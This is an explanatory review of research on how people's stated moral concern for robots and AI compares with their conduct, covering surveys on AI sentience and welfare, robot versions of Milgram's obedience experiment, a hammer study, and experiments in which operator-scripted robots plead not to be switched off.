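# What people say about the moral treatment of robots and AI, and how they treat them

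## What people say they owe machines, and how conduct is measured

Researchers can study how people regard the moral standing of robots and other artificial intelligence (AI) systems by asking them, usually in a survey, whether harming a machine is wrong or whether the law should protect it. They can also give people a chance to hurt a machine, switch it off, or give something up to spare it, and observe what they do. What people say often doesn't match how they behave. When people rate how much present-day machines can feel, they put nearly all of them close to the bottom of the scale, and they rate ChatGPT the same as a rock. Yet in an experiment that the psychologist Aike Horstmann and colleagues published in 2018, 13 of 43 people left a small robot running after it begged them not to switch it off.

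This report distinguishes stated moral concern, which is what people say about whether a machine's treatment matters morally, from conduct, which is what an observer sees them do to a machine. Answers about what one would do in a hypothetical situation count as stated concern, because the choice has no real consequences.

### What surveys find

Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) recruited 975 US adults for *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. Each participant saw 13 of 26 entities, each presented with a name, a two-sentence description and a picture. Fourteen of the 26 were AI systems, and the others ranged from a plate to an adult human. To measure attributed sentience, or how far a person believes a machine can feel, the researchers asked "To what extent can this entity experience physical or emotional pain?" and then the same about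 pleasure, on a scale from 0 to 100. An adult human averaged 97, the Roomba vacuum cleaner 5 and the plate just under 4. The highest-rated AI system, a robot puppy called Jennie designed as a companion, averaged 17, far below an ant. ChatGPT's ratings did not differ significantly from those of a rock or a hard drive.

The same participants were less dismissive when the questions turned to morality. Asked how morally wrong it would be to harm each entity, and how far it deserves moral concern, they gave the Roomba 18 points, Jennie 36 and the rock 12. Every AI system scored above the rock and below the ant. The Roomba scored 13 points higher on morality than on feeling, but the rock's score rose by a similar amount, so part of the increase may only reflect a reluctance to drag a slider all the way to zero. Participants credited a river with slightly less feeling than Jennie but a much stronger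 claim to moral treatment than any AI system on the list, so the moral questions partly measure something unrelated to suffering, perhaps dislike of waste or respect for other people's property. Among the AI systems, perceived feeling still had the largest effect on the moral ratings, more than twice that of perceived agency (the capacity to plan and exercise self-control).

These judgements concern existing machines, which most people think feel little or nothing. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 US adults, also from Prolific, in May 2024 about AI with subjective experience, meaning AI that perceives and feels things, including pleasure and pain, from its own viewpoint. They asked whether society should protect the welfare of various groups for their own sake. For AI with subjective experience, 43% agreed and 32% disagreed, compared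 with 22% and 53% for AI without it. For animals, 91% agreed. Of the 341 respondents who also considered an AI system that they were confident had subjective experience, 48% agreed that it should "have protection under the law from harm and mistreatment" and 28% disagreed.

The condition doubles the support, but respondents mostly thought that no existing machine meets it. The median respondent put the chance that any AI system with subjective experience existed in 2024 at 5%. Respondents said they would need to be 67% confident, at the median, before granting a system at least some moral consideration. By that standard, the typical respondent owes present machines very little, and presumably owes a toy robot in a laboratory even less, because the 5% covers all AI systems, including the most advanced. Someone who wants legal protection for AI that can suffer and then smashes a toy robot is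 not a hypocrite, provided that they believe the toy feels nothing. The 22% is probably the better baseline for the machines in most experiments.

Other polling has found more favourable attitudes. The Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, has run the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS) since 2021. In 2023, 71% of its respondents agreed that sentient AI deserve to be treated with respect, and 38% supported legal rights for them. Wording probably explains much of the gap between 71% and 43%, since protecting welfare might require sacrifices that showing respect does not. The surveys also calculate percentages differently. The AIMS researchers exclude people with no opinion, while Dreksler and colleagues include "don't know" answers.

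Results also depend on the sample. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared 1,099 US adults from Ipsos and other polling panels, recruited to match the census, with 1,510 from Prolific. Both groups took the AIMS survey in November and December 2024. The Prolific group expressed less moral concern for AI, averaging 2.51 on the survey's index against 2.94, and fewer of them believed that sentient AI already existed (11% against 17%). In the census-matched group, another 45% said that it did not exist and 38% were unsure. The ratings of the 26 entities and the 43% figure both come from Prolific participants, so both may somewhat understate the wider public's concern, though probably not by enough to raise ChatGPT's rating to the level of the animals' ratings.

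In the census-matched group, 48% said they had had none of the listed experiences with robots and AI, which ranged from holding a conversation with one to reading a book about AI ethics. Only 4% had seen anyone abuse a robot in person. Many respondents were therefore giving views on something they had little experience of, and Dreksler and colleagues warn that such answers may be unstable and may not match what people do.

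### The media equation

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, two communication researchers at Stanford University, gave the best-known reason for expecting people to treat machines better than their answers imply. Their 1996 book *The Media Equation* argued that people apply social rules to computers and other media as if these were people. Nass and other colleagues had already made this argument about computers in 1994, under the slogan "computers are social actors".

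The argument is that people's social responses to machines are automatic. People have habits for dealing with one another, such as answering when spoken to or stopping when someone cries out. Cues trigger these habits, such as a voice, a face, or a reply that fits what one has just said. Until recently, anything that gave such cues was alive and usually human, so nobody needed to check whether someone was really there. A machine that gives the same cues triggers the same habits. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, distinguish this from anthropomorphism, which is ascribing human qualities such as feelings or intentions to something that is not human. They treat anthropomorphism as intentional and the social response as unconscious. Their experiments dealt with deliberate judgement. They described an AI to 2,702 people as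 autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to feel), both or neither. Describing it as sentient raised moral consideration for AI more than describing it as autonomous did.

If both accounts are right, people answer a questionnaire from their beliefs about machines, and they give a low number because they believe machines feel little. When they face a robot that talks and looks at them, they hold the same belief but also respond out of habit, without first consulting it. A person can sincerely say that the robot feels nothing and still find it hard to press the switch. The thesis therefore implies that people treat machines more kindly than their stated views suggest, and that this difference should grow as the machine gives more social cues, of which a name and a picture on a screen provide very few.

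This implication is limited, though, because social rules cover retaliation and ridicule as well as politeness. A person who swears at a chatbot may also be treating it as a person. In a laboratory, participants are also responding to a human experimenter in the room or nearby, and doing what a host asks is a strong social rule. The thesis therefore predicts kindness mainly when nobody is pressing participants to act otherwise and the machine has done nothing to offend them. A theory this flexible could fit any result, but it would count against the thesis if people treated a talkative, expressive machine exactly as they treat a mute one.

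Pauketat, Shank and their co-authors also record two proposed limits on the effect. Some researchers think that social responses to machines develop with repeated exposure, so a single short session with an unfamiliar robot would understate the consideration people come to show. Others think that these responses depend on how new the technology is, so the same session would overstate how much consideration lasts.

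### What experimenters record

"Conduct" covers different kinds of acts that need not go together. Caviola (2025) points out in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* that a stated belief that AI is sentient might affect whom people choose as friends but not how they vote. The smaller acts that experimenters can observe need not go together either, and each can be interpreted in more than one way.

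Refusal is the simplest behavior to count, because the participant declines to give the shock, strike the blow or press the off switch. It also most resembles taking a moral stand, but people refuse for other reasons too, such as thinking the robot looks expensive or being curious about what it will do next. They may also have guessed what the experimenter hopes to see. The cues behind such guesses, called demand characteristics, can also encourage compliance, since an instruction to hit a robot is a strong hint that hitting is expected. Participants who comply may still dislike doing so.

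Hesitation time is the number of seconds between an instruction or invitation to harm or switch off a machine and the participant's move to do it. It might reveal a dislike of the act even in people who go through with it. It distinguishes someone who hits the switch at once from someone who stands over it for half a minute first, whereas a count of refusals would group them together. But surprise also takes time. When a robot speaks up unexpectedly, anyone might stop to listen or wonder whether the machine has broken, without feeling concern for it. A control condition in which the robot says something equally unexpected but irrelevant would help to separate surprise from concern.

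Both measures depend on what participants think they are dealing with. Experimenters often use the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person operates a robot that participants believe is acting on its own. If participants realize that someone is operating the robot, their behavior shows how considerate they are to the operator rather than to a machine.

Experimenters who measure force get a quantity rather than a yes or no, such as the voltage chosen, the number of blows or the state of the machine afterwards. Gentle treatment may reflect pity, or just care with other people's equipment. Heavy treatment is also ambiguous, because someone who wants to finish quickly may hit once and very hard, while someone with no qualms may tap half-heartedly. Force is easier to interpret when the same participant also handles an object that nobody thinks can feel.

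Money gives researchers a common unit for measuring conduct. If a participant gives up part of a payment to spare a machine, sparing it was worth at least that much to them, but the sum doesn't show why. They may have wanted to relieve guilt or to look decent in front of the researcher, which costs little when the stakes are a few cents. Donations are a less direct measure, since they don't involve sparing a particular robot. *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* (Pauketat and Anthis, 2022) surveyed 300 Americans and included donations to charitable organisations among its measures of moral consideration, along with ratings of mind and support for AI rights. Its eight measures fell into three clusters, which Pauketat and Anthis named mind perception, psychological expansion and practical consideration. This suggests that stated concern, like conduct, may not be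 a single quantity.

Unlike the other measures, insults usually occur without any instruction, in ordinary chat logs and public places, so an experimenter's expectations explain less. But they are harder to interpret morally, because abuse may express contempt or may equally come from annoyance at a useless answer, a wish to test the program's limits, or the presence of friends. People can also insult a machine without believing it can be hurt, as when they curse at printers.

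### Two meanings of "gap"

A reported gap between what people say about machines and what they do can mean two things, and each needs its own evidence. It can be a difference in level, where a group expresses more or less concern than its conduct shows. It can also be a failure of prediction, where knowing how much concern a person states does not help predict how that person will act.

Suppose 100 people say whether harming a certain robot is wrong, and then each gets the chance to harm it. Sixty say it is wrong, and 70 harm it. Since 60 and 70 add up to 130, at least 30 of the 100 people must have harmed the robot after saying this was wrong. The totals alone establish this difference in level, but they don't identify the 30 or more people. The table shows two invented groups that share these totals and differ in everything else.

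| | Said harming is wrong | Did not say so | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, harmed the robot | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Group A, spared it | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Group B, harmed the robot | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| Group B, spared it | 18 | 12 | 30 |

In group A, what people say about harming the robot helps predict whether they will do it. Everyone who did not call it wrong went on to harm the robot, compared with half of those who did. Concern in group A is real but often too weak to stop people. In group B, people's opinions do not help predict what they will do, since 42 of the 60 who objected harmed the robot and so did 28 of the other 40, which is 70% in both cases.

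On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the correlation between statement and act is 0.53 in group A and 0 in group B. These totals don't allow a correlation above 0.53, because 60 people objected to harming the robot but only 30 spared it, so at least 30 objectors must have harmed it. A large gap between the number who object and the number who spare the robot therefore limits how well statements can predict acts. In an experiment where nearly everyone complied, a modest correlation may be close to the highest possible.

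Matching totals can mislead just as badly. Suppose that in a third group of 100 people, 60 say that harming the robot is wrong and 40 harm it. The 40 could all be people who didn't object, but they could also be 24 objectors and 16 others. Objectors and others would then again harm the robot at the same rate (40%), so people's answers wouldn't predict their conduct, even though the share who objected matches the share who did no harm (60%).

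People can also treat robots more kindly than their stated views require. If 10 people in 100 think it wrong to switch a robot off and 30 leave it on, then at least 20 left it on without thinking it wrong to switch it off. This doesn't show that they were insincere, because thinking an act permissible doesn't commit anyone to doing it. People who harm a robot after calling that harm wrong, however, do act against their stated view. The media equation, curiosity, worry about damaging the equipment, or a moral reason that the survey question didn't cover could explain the unexpected kindness.

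Comparing Horstmann's participants with the ratings of ChatGPT shows, at most, a rough difference in level. Her participants were in Germany and met a robot that spoke to them, while the raters were Americans who, years later, looked at pictures and short descriptions. Rating how much a thing can feel is also different from judging whether switching it off is wrong. The comparison can't show whether what people say predicts what they do. To test that, a researcher needs a statement and an act from the same person about the same machine, and has to decide which to collect first. Asking about the robot's feelings first may make people gentler, while people asked afterwards may answer in ways that justify what they did.

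## Ordered to shock or smash a robot

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, ran the best-known experiments on obedience in 1961 and 1962. In the version he described in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), volunteers believed they were helping with a study of memory. They were told to give a man, called the learner, an electric shock whenever he answered wrongly, and to make each shock stronger than the last. The learner was an actor and felt nothing, but almost all the volunteers thought the shocks were real. In *Robot Abuse* (2005), Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues repeated the procedure at the Technical University of Eindhoven with a robot as the learner.

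### Twenty out of twenty

Each participant sat at a table facing the robot, with a voltage console connected to it by cables. The experimenter explained that the robot had a new emotional learning algorithm that was sensitive to electricity. The participant had to teach it 20 word pairs and give it a shock after every mistake, adding 15 volts each time, up to 450. As the voltage rose, the robot shook its arms harder, and a synthesized voice gave protests like those in Milgram's script, including "Please, please stop" and "My circuits cannot handle the voltage." The experimenter stayed in the room and, when a participant wanted to stop, urged them to go on. Participants could end the session early only if they still refused after three urgings.

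All 20 participants, who were students or employees of the university, went to 450 volts. Each received five euros. Bartneck and colleagues write that the participants "showed compassion for the robot" but that the experimenter's urging was always enough to make them continue. The researchers don't report how many people objected, how often the experimenter had to step in, or how much anyone thought the robot could feel. Because nobody stopped, the study could not have shown whether concern for the robot predicts who will stop, even if it had measured concern well.

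The instructions may have made the robot's protests less persuasive. Before the first shock, participants heard that they must continue even if the robot refused to, so its refusal would have looked like part of the procedure. The cover story that the algorithm responds to electricity may have had the same effect, since participants could see the shocks as a way of teaching the robot and its complaints as just something the new software produced.

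### The human comparison

Bartneck and colleagues compared their result with Milgram's own data, in which 40% of volunteers went to 450 volts and the highest shock averaged 315 volts. They did not run their own group with a human learner. *Exploring the abuse of robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008) retells the experiment and attributes the 315 volts to Milgram. The sample size is also consistent with the use of Milgram's data, because the statistical test covers 60 people, the 20 in Eindhoven plus 40 of Milgram's.

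Other papers usually cite 65% for Milgram, which is also correct but comes from a different version of the experiment. In that version, published in 1963, the learner sat in the next room, and the volunteers heard him only when he pounded on the wall at 300 and 315 volts. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) collects the counts for all of Milgram's versions. Obedience fell as the learner came closer and almost disappeared when volunteers could choose the voltage.

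| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, no voice | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Learner in the next room, voice audible | 25 of 40 (63%) |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Volunteer holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Learner in the next room, volunteer free to choose the voltage | 1 of 40 (3%) |
| Robot learner on the table, Eindhoven | 20 of 20 (100%) |

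The robot sat in front of the participants, so the fair comparison is with the version that put the learner in the same room. Even compared with the 65% figure, the result is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 14 refusals in the 65% version had fallen at random among 60 people, a given group of 20 would have had none about once in 750 tries.

The bigger problem is that the two groups differed in much more than whether the learner was a person or a robot. The volunteers in Milgram's 1963 paper were men from the New Haven area, including postal clerks, salesmen and labourers. The Eindhoven participants worked or studied at a technical university four decades later, presumably knew more about machines, and may have heard of Milgram's experiment.

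*A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) is a closer comparison in one respect, because its learner was a virtual character and participants knew that nothing real was happening to it. According to a correction that Bartneck and Hu added to their own paper, 17 of the 23 people who could see the character went to the maximum, and the other six stopped before then. Knowing that the victim is artificial therefore doesn't guarantee full compliance, and something else about the Eindhoven set-up, perhaps the warning that the robot might refuse, may have contributed to the full compliance there.

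Bartneck and colleagues concluded that people have fewer concerns about abusing robots than about abusing humans, and that the media equation has limits. The first conclusion is probably true, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. The second depends on a strong reading of the media equation, which predicts that people will be exactly as cruel to robots as to one another. Obeying the experimenter is also a social response.

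### The hammer experiment

Because every participant had reached the top of the voltage scale, Bartneck and Hu suspected that some would have gone further if they could. The next experiment therefore asked people to destroy a small robot with a hammer. *Killing a Robot* (Bartneck, 2006) describes the plan, which called for 40 participants. *To kill a mockingbird robot* (Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues, 2007) reports the results from 25 design students.

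The robot was a Crawling Microbug, a cheap machine with two light sensors that steer it towards a flashlight. For 14 participants, the researchers set both sensors to full sensitivity, and the robot followed the beam. For the other 11, they turned one sensor far down, and the robot wandered roughly at random. A smaller reduction had failed in a trial run, where 16 students saw no clear difference in intelligence between the two settings.

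Participants played with the robot for three minutes. They believed that a computer was tracking it through cameras to judge whether artificial evolution had made it intelligent enough. The robot always failed this test. The experimenter then gave them a hammer and told them to kill the robot immediately, because otherwise it might pass on its genes to the next generation of robots. If they hesitated, the experimenter told them that killing it was absolutely necessary for the study. The experimenter repeated the order until the robot stopped moving and its lights went out, at which point it counted as dead. The session would have ended if a participant had refused three times in a row.

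All 25 robots were damaged, and 17 lost at least one piece or were close to total destruction. The wandering robots took 9.6 blows and broke into 6.9 pieces on average, compared with 3.4 blows and 4.9 pieces for those that followed the light. Only the difference in blows was statistically significant, and only just (p = 0.045).

Bartneck and colleagues doubted that the damage could show whether people were gentler with the robot that seemed cleverer, although the result suggests they were. Participants had to keep hitting the robot until it was dead, so a low number of blows shows that they killed it quickly, not that they were reluctant to. Someone who felt sorry for the robot might kill it with one hard blow to spare it suffering, which would leave many pieces, or tap it a little harder each time to limit the damage, which would take many blows. The researchers saw both patterns on video.

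Skill with a hammer also affected the numbers. Women averaged 8.1 blows and men 4.8, yet the men broke their robots into more pieces (6.9 against 4.1), and the researchers thought the women found the hammer harder to handle. Across all participants, the number of blows did not correlate significantly with the number of pieces, although both were meant to measure destructiveness. Bartneck and Hu also suggest that the robots' cost may have made people hesitate, just as they would hesitate longer to break a Fabergé egg than a Nestlé chocolate egg.

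The paper's most favourable statistic is that the number of blows and the number of pieces together identified which robot a participant had in 76% of cases, against what it gives as a chance level of 50%. But 14 of the 25 participants had the light-following robot, so guessing that robot every time would be right in 56% of cases.

The researchers had meant to record how long participants hesitated and how many times the experimenter had to repeat the order. Both measures might have helped, but the video camera malfunctioned and captured no sound for two thirds of the participants. One participant said "I didn't like to kill the poor boy", and another called the procedure inhumane. In the few usable videos, almost everyone giggled or laughed towards the end.

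In Milgram's experiment, 14 of the 40 volunteers laughed nervously, and they were careful to explain afterwards that they had not enjoyed shocking the learner. Bartneck and Hu interpret the laughter in Eindhoven in the same way, as relief from a conflict between the order and a reluctance to carry it out. They may be right, but participants may also have been amused at being solemnly told to kill a toy bug with a hammer before it could breed.

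### How much an order can hide

People also follow experimenters' orders when the victim is a person, so these results don't necessarily mean that people do not care what happens to robots. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* describes a series of experiments in which people were ordered to send someone real shocks. Only 27 of the roughly 800 volunteers disobeyed. If around 97% of people comply with such orders, about half of all groups of 20 will contain nobody who refuses. Twenty out of twenty would therefore be unsurprising even if people cared about robots as much as about one another, at least for shocks of the strength used in those experiments, which was presumably far below 450 volts.

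In *The morality of abusing a robot* (2020), Bartneck and Merel Keijsers write that his earlier hammer study may have measured "obedience rather than robot abuse", because the participants had explicit instructions to destroy the robots. Some people who agreed to strike a humanoid robot in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet* also named authority as a reason.

Measuring how much of the conduct is due to the order requires a second group that knows it may decline. Neither Eindhoven experiment had such a group. Götz, Mitschke and Eder (2023) made this comparison with beetles in *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*. They told 45 volunteers that the study was about "what destruction feels like" and had each use a modified coffee grinder on coffee beans, then a paper crane, and finally seven live flour beetles, one after another. The volunteers believed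 they were grinding the beetles, but a false bottom caught the insects unharmed.

One group received only the instruction. If a participant objected, the experimenter said "Follow my instructions. I am responsible", and after a second objection he said the study's purpose made it necessary to proceed. The other group received nearly the same instruction and the same pressure, but the experimenter added that the decision was theirs. In the first group, 22 of 23 people ground the beetles, 19 of them without urging. In the second group, 7 of 22 ground them.

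A small reminder was enough to make two thirds of the second group refuse, so the first group's compliance doesn't show that people are indifferent to beetles. Even those who complied weren't indifferent, since they reported less pleasure and more arousal after the beetles than after the beans or the crane. Before the first task, everyone had marked which of 28 entities, including bugs and coffee beans, deserved moral consideration. This may have made both groups more protective of the beetles, but it can't explain the difference between them.

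The difference shrank when Götz and colleagues repeated the experiment with 61 people. 22 of 31 complied under the plain order, and 11 of 30 did after the reminder. The effect was still large, but the plain order was much less effective than the first result suggested.

In the first experiment, 21 of the 22 people who heard that the decision was theirs still ground up the paper crane, and in the second, 25 of 30 ground up beetles that were already dead. Reminding people of their freedom lets them act on an objection if they have one, but it does not make them refuse to destroy just anything. If participants in Eindhoven had known that they could decline, they might have spared the robot, as people spared live beetles, or destroyed it, as they did the crane. The remark about the "poor boy" may reflect some objection, but people can say such things without being willing to disobey.

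Researchers disagree about what an order does to the person who follows it. Milgram thought that obedient people stop feeling responsible and hold the authority responsible instead. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* partly supports him, since volunteers under orders felt less responsibility, and less empathy for the victim's pain, than volunteers who could choose. But in the second beetle experiment, the people who complied rated themselves more responsible for the live beetles than for the beans or the dead beetles, and many chose the top of the scale. If orders do reduce empathy, participants' feelings in a study like the robot version of Milgram are also a poor guide to how much they would ordinarily care.

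### What onlookers say

People who only watch someone mistreat a robot often disapprove. Bartneck and Keijsers used a special-effects video by Corridor Digital in which several people torment a humanoid robot that is trying to carry a box. The company had animated the robot over footage of a human actor, so every scene existed in two versions, identical except for the victim. Each participant saw either the human or the robot version of 14 clips, with abuse that ranged from insults to a gunshot, and rated the behavior in each clip on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "required". The average rating was 2.40 among the 59 people who watched the human victim and 2.53 among the 68 who watched the robot. Both averages lie between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon", and the difference was not statistically significant.

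This result may not mean that people find it as wrong to abuse a robot as to abuse a person. The researchers had excluded 39 people who knew the video or found it unrealistic. With them included, participants rated abusing the robot as slightly more acceptable than abusing the human (2.61 against 2.41, p = 0.076). Of those who found the clips unrealistic, 23 had watched the human version and 11 the robot version. Some of the remaining viewers of the human version may also have noticed that the victim was acting, and judged his tormentors more leniently. The acceptability scale is also rather blunt, because people can find two acts unacceptable but think one far worse.

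In two further clips the victim fights back, which viewers found less acceptable from the robot (2.99) than from the human (3.74). Bartneck and Keijsers speculate that people grant robots protection from harm but no right of self-defence. They also use this result to explain why viewers rated the abuse of the robot and the human equally. They argue that viewers who objected to all violence would also have judged the two victims alike for fighting back, so the equal ratings more likely came from seeing the robot as humanlike. This argument is shaky, because the same result shows that viewers did not treat the robot as a person.

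A robot's appearance also seems to affect how onlookers react. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 201 people one of three online videos, each about 35 seconds long. In the first, a person tears the legs off a spider-like robot one by one. In the other two, people laugh at, kick and push either a simple two-legged robot or a full humanoid. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which apparently analyses the same sample, reports average anger of 3.04 for the spider, 4.19 for the two-legged robot and 4.12 for the humanoid. The spider's average is about 1.1 points below the other two, a gap of more than half a standard deviation.

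However, the videos differed in the kind of abuse as well as in the robot. The abusers laugh only in the two videos that made viewers angrier, so viewers may have been reacting to the laughter.

Onlookers' reported feelings don't always match their facial expressions, either. Software that tracked the viewers through their webcams counted an average of 0.42 brief angry expressions per person for the two-legged robot, 0.06 for the humanoid and 0.01 for the spider. Yet the humanoid's viewers said they were just as angry as the two-legged robot's viewers.

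The 2026 paper also divided participants by their moral outlook, according to whether they put relatively more weight on care and fairness or on loyalty, authority and purity. Yang and colleagues conclude that a robot's human likeness determines whether people extend moral consideration to it, and that people's moral outlook shapes how they reason about it. The numerical results support the first conclusion better than the second, which comes from the written answers. Moral outlook made no significant difference to anger, and its effect did not depend on which robot people saw.

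Most people who saw the spider robot dismissed the matter, but one wrote, "It is morally acceptable, I still felt hurt seeing it". Many who saw the other two robots condemned the abusers without claiming that the robot had suffered. One asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" This kind of objection may explain part of what surveys find, because people who believe a machine feels nothing can still call it wrong to harm it if they think the act reflects badly on the person who does it.

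These onlookers called the abuse of robots unacceptable, while the Eindhoven participants shocked a robot up to the highest voltage. This may be partly because the participants believed they were contributing to research, whereas the onlookers were mostly judging strangers who mistreated a robot for no evident purpose. Purpose seems to matter to onlookers too. Some of those who excused the person tearing off the spider's legs thought it was "probably a test to see how it would react", and they might have found nothing wrong with what happened in Eindhoven.

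A similar contrast appears when the victim is human. Milgram described his experiment to 14 psychology students at Yale and asked them to predict how 100 Americans would behave. On average they expected about one to go to 450 volts, and the highest guess was three. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 participants went to 450 volts.

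## Asked to switch off a robot that pleads

In several experiments, a robot asked people not to switch it off, an ordinary act that usually does a machine no damage. Participants were under much less pressure than those in the Eindhoven hammer study, because nobody repeated the order when they hesitated. Some chose to leave the robot running.

### The cat robot

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues had people play Mastermind, a game of working out a hidden row of colours, with a robot called the iCat. The robot was 38 centimetres tall and had a cat's face that could smile or frown. The experimenter controlled it from another room. It made clever suggestions to some participants and poor ones to others. It was also either agreeable, asking kindly whether it could make a suggestion, or disagreeable, insisting that it was its turn. Before the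 game, everyone read that they would have to switch the robot off afterwards and that this would erase its memory and personality forever.

After eight minutes, the experimenter used a walkie-talkie to tell the participant, who was alone with the robot, to switch it off. In all four versions of the experiment, the robot immediately began to beg, with lines such as "You are not going to switch me off are you?" The switch was a dial that slowed the robot's speech as participants turned it and sped it up again if they turned it back. Bartneck and colleagues write that nobody forced or even encouraged participants after the first instruction, although Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* later reported that an observing scientist had forced them to turn the machine off.

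All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. The researchers had recruited 49, but they lost data from seven because a software error kept repeating the same puzzle, and from four because of other irregularities. People took an average of 34.5 seconds to switch the robot off when it was both agreeable and clever, and 11.8 seconds when it was neither. The often repeated finding that people hesitate three times as long to switch off a likeable robot comes from this comparison. Either quality alone made much less difference. The average was 17.7 seconds for an agreeable robot that played badly and 15.3 for a clever one that was disagreeable.

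Only eight people met the agreeable and clever robot, and their times varied so widely (a standard deviation of 23 seconds) that one or two very slow participants could have raised the average a lot. The effect of cleverness was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and the effect of agreeableness was somewhat clearer (p = 0.015). Bartneck and colleagues advise "great care" with the results.

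They treated hesitation as a measure of how alive the robot seemed. They argued that participants were returning a favour to a helpful partner, as the media equation predicts. Sparing a helper, they reasoned, only makes sense if being switched off is bad for it, which requires it to be alive to some degree. This last step is doubtful, because a player may be sorry to lose a good partner, or find it awkward to cut off someone polite, without thinking that the partner is alive.

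The timing is another problem, because the clock ran from the instruction until the dial reached "off" and so included any conversation in between. According to KAZU (2013), an American public radio station, one woman told the robot "Yes. No. I will switch you off!" and then didn't, and others apologised to it while they delayed. People may just have found it harder to stop talking to an agreeable, clever robot. Since the iCat begged in every condition, the experiment can't show how much of the delay the begging caused.

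### An invitation instead of an order

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, included a robot that stayed silent. Their 85 participants, nearly all students and mostly in technical subjects, each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, supposedly to test a new algorithm. Participants planned a week by showing Nao activity cards, then answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A hidden operator controlled Nao using a prepared script (the Wizard of Oz method). The researchers told participants that the experimenter, who was in another room, could neither see nor hear them.

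For some participants, Nao was sociable. It joked and talked about itself, and when they chose pizza, it claimed to have once eaten one as big as itself. For the others, it was businesslike and answered the same choice with "You prefer pizza. This worked well. Let us continue." An experimenter had shown participants the off button beforehand, among other functions, but had not mentioned that they would get to choose whether to use it. At the end, they heard over a loudspeaker that saving the data would take some time, and then "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." Nao then either stayed silent or cried "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared it would stay dark.

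Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 who didn't hear it. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p < 0.001). Whether Nao had been sociable or businesslike did not significantly affect the decision.

| Nao's conversation | Reaction to the invitation | People who left it on | Average hesitation of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociable | Plea | 5 of 21 | 6.2 seconds |
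| Businesslike | Plea | 8 of 22 | 14.4 seconds |
| Sociable | Silence | 0 | 5.1 seconds |
| Businesslike | Silence | 1 | 4.3 seconds |

The split of the 13 into five and eight is inferred. The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive* (2018) reports that more than a third of the 22 people in the businesslike group left the robot on, and eight is the only number that fits the averages Horstmann and colleagues published.

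Of the 43 people who heard the robot plead, 30 (70%) tried to switch it off, but some press reports exaggerated how many refused. BGR's *Would you be able to turn off this cute robot* (2018) said "a little less than half" did. A summary in Slashdot's *New study finds it's harder to turn off a robot* called volunteers "likely to refuse", although it also gave the correct count of 13 out of 43. With so few participants, the share who would leave the robot on could plausibly be anywhere between about 19% and 45%, which is still a minority.

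"Refused" may also be the wrong word, since nobody had given an order. Horstmann and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether the sentence about switching off had sounded like a request (1) or a free choice (5). The answers averaged 2.92 and were spread widely across the scale. The 13 people who left Nao on may therefore include some who heard a request and disobeyed the experimenter in a small way, and others who heard a free choice and only turned down an offer. Some of the 30 who switched the robot off may likewise have thought the experimenter wanted them to.

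### What the pause measured

Horstmann and colleagues timed hesitation from the end of the announcement or plea to the first press of the button. The times therefore exclude the plea itself and any repeat presses, which 35 of the 71 people who tried to switch the robot off needed. People who switched Nao off after a plea hesitated for 10.0 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 seconds when it did not plead.

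Nearly all of this difference comes from the businesslike robot. After it pleaded, people waited an average of 14.4 seconds, ten seconds longer than when it stayed silent, while the sociable robot's plea added only about one second. The researchers had predicted that the sociable robot's plea would have the larger effect, as it should if people hesitate out of sympathy. People liked the sociable robot better, and those who liked it better reported more stress afterwards, but liking had no significant effect on how long they waited.

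Horstmann and colleagues attribute the long pauses to two conflicting impressions of the robot. The businesslike robot had shown no feelings for ten minutes and then suddenly said it was afraid, and participants needed time to make sense of that. This explanation is plausible, but it means that the pauses partly reflect surprise, and the experiment had no control condition to separate surprise from concern.

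The 14.4-second average is also unreliable. It excludes everyone who left the robot on, so it is based on only 14 people. Their times had a standard deviation of 15.4 seconds, so a few of them must have waited much longer than the average. The people excluded were also presumably the most concerned for the robot, if concern is what the pause reflects.

### Reasons for leaving it on

The 14 people who left Nao on, including the one who had heard no plea, wrote down why, and some gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for the robot because it had said it was afraid, and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had been free to choose, two wondered whether the robot would go on interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the objection.

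Pity for the robot and respect for its will are moral reasons to leave it on, because they treat its fear or wishes as mattering. One man wrote that a good human would not want to put anyone or anything in a position to experience fear. Having a free choice made it acceptable to leave the robot on but doesn't explain why anyone would want to. The participants who met a silent Nao had the same choice, and only one of the 42 left it on. Participants who were curious about what the robot would do next were following their own interest. If the fear of doing something wrong shows consideration, it is for the researchers and their equipment. One woman wrote that she wasn't sure how to operate the robot. Surprise better explains why someone would hesitate than why they would decide to leave the robot on.

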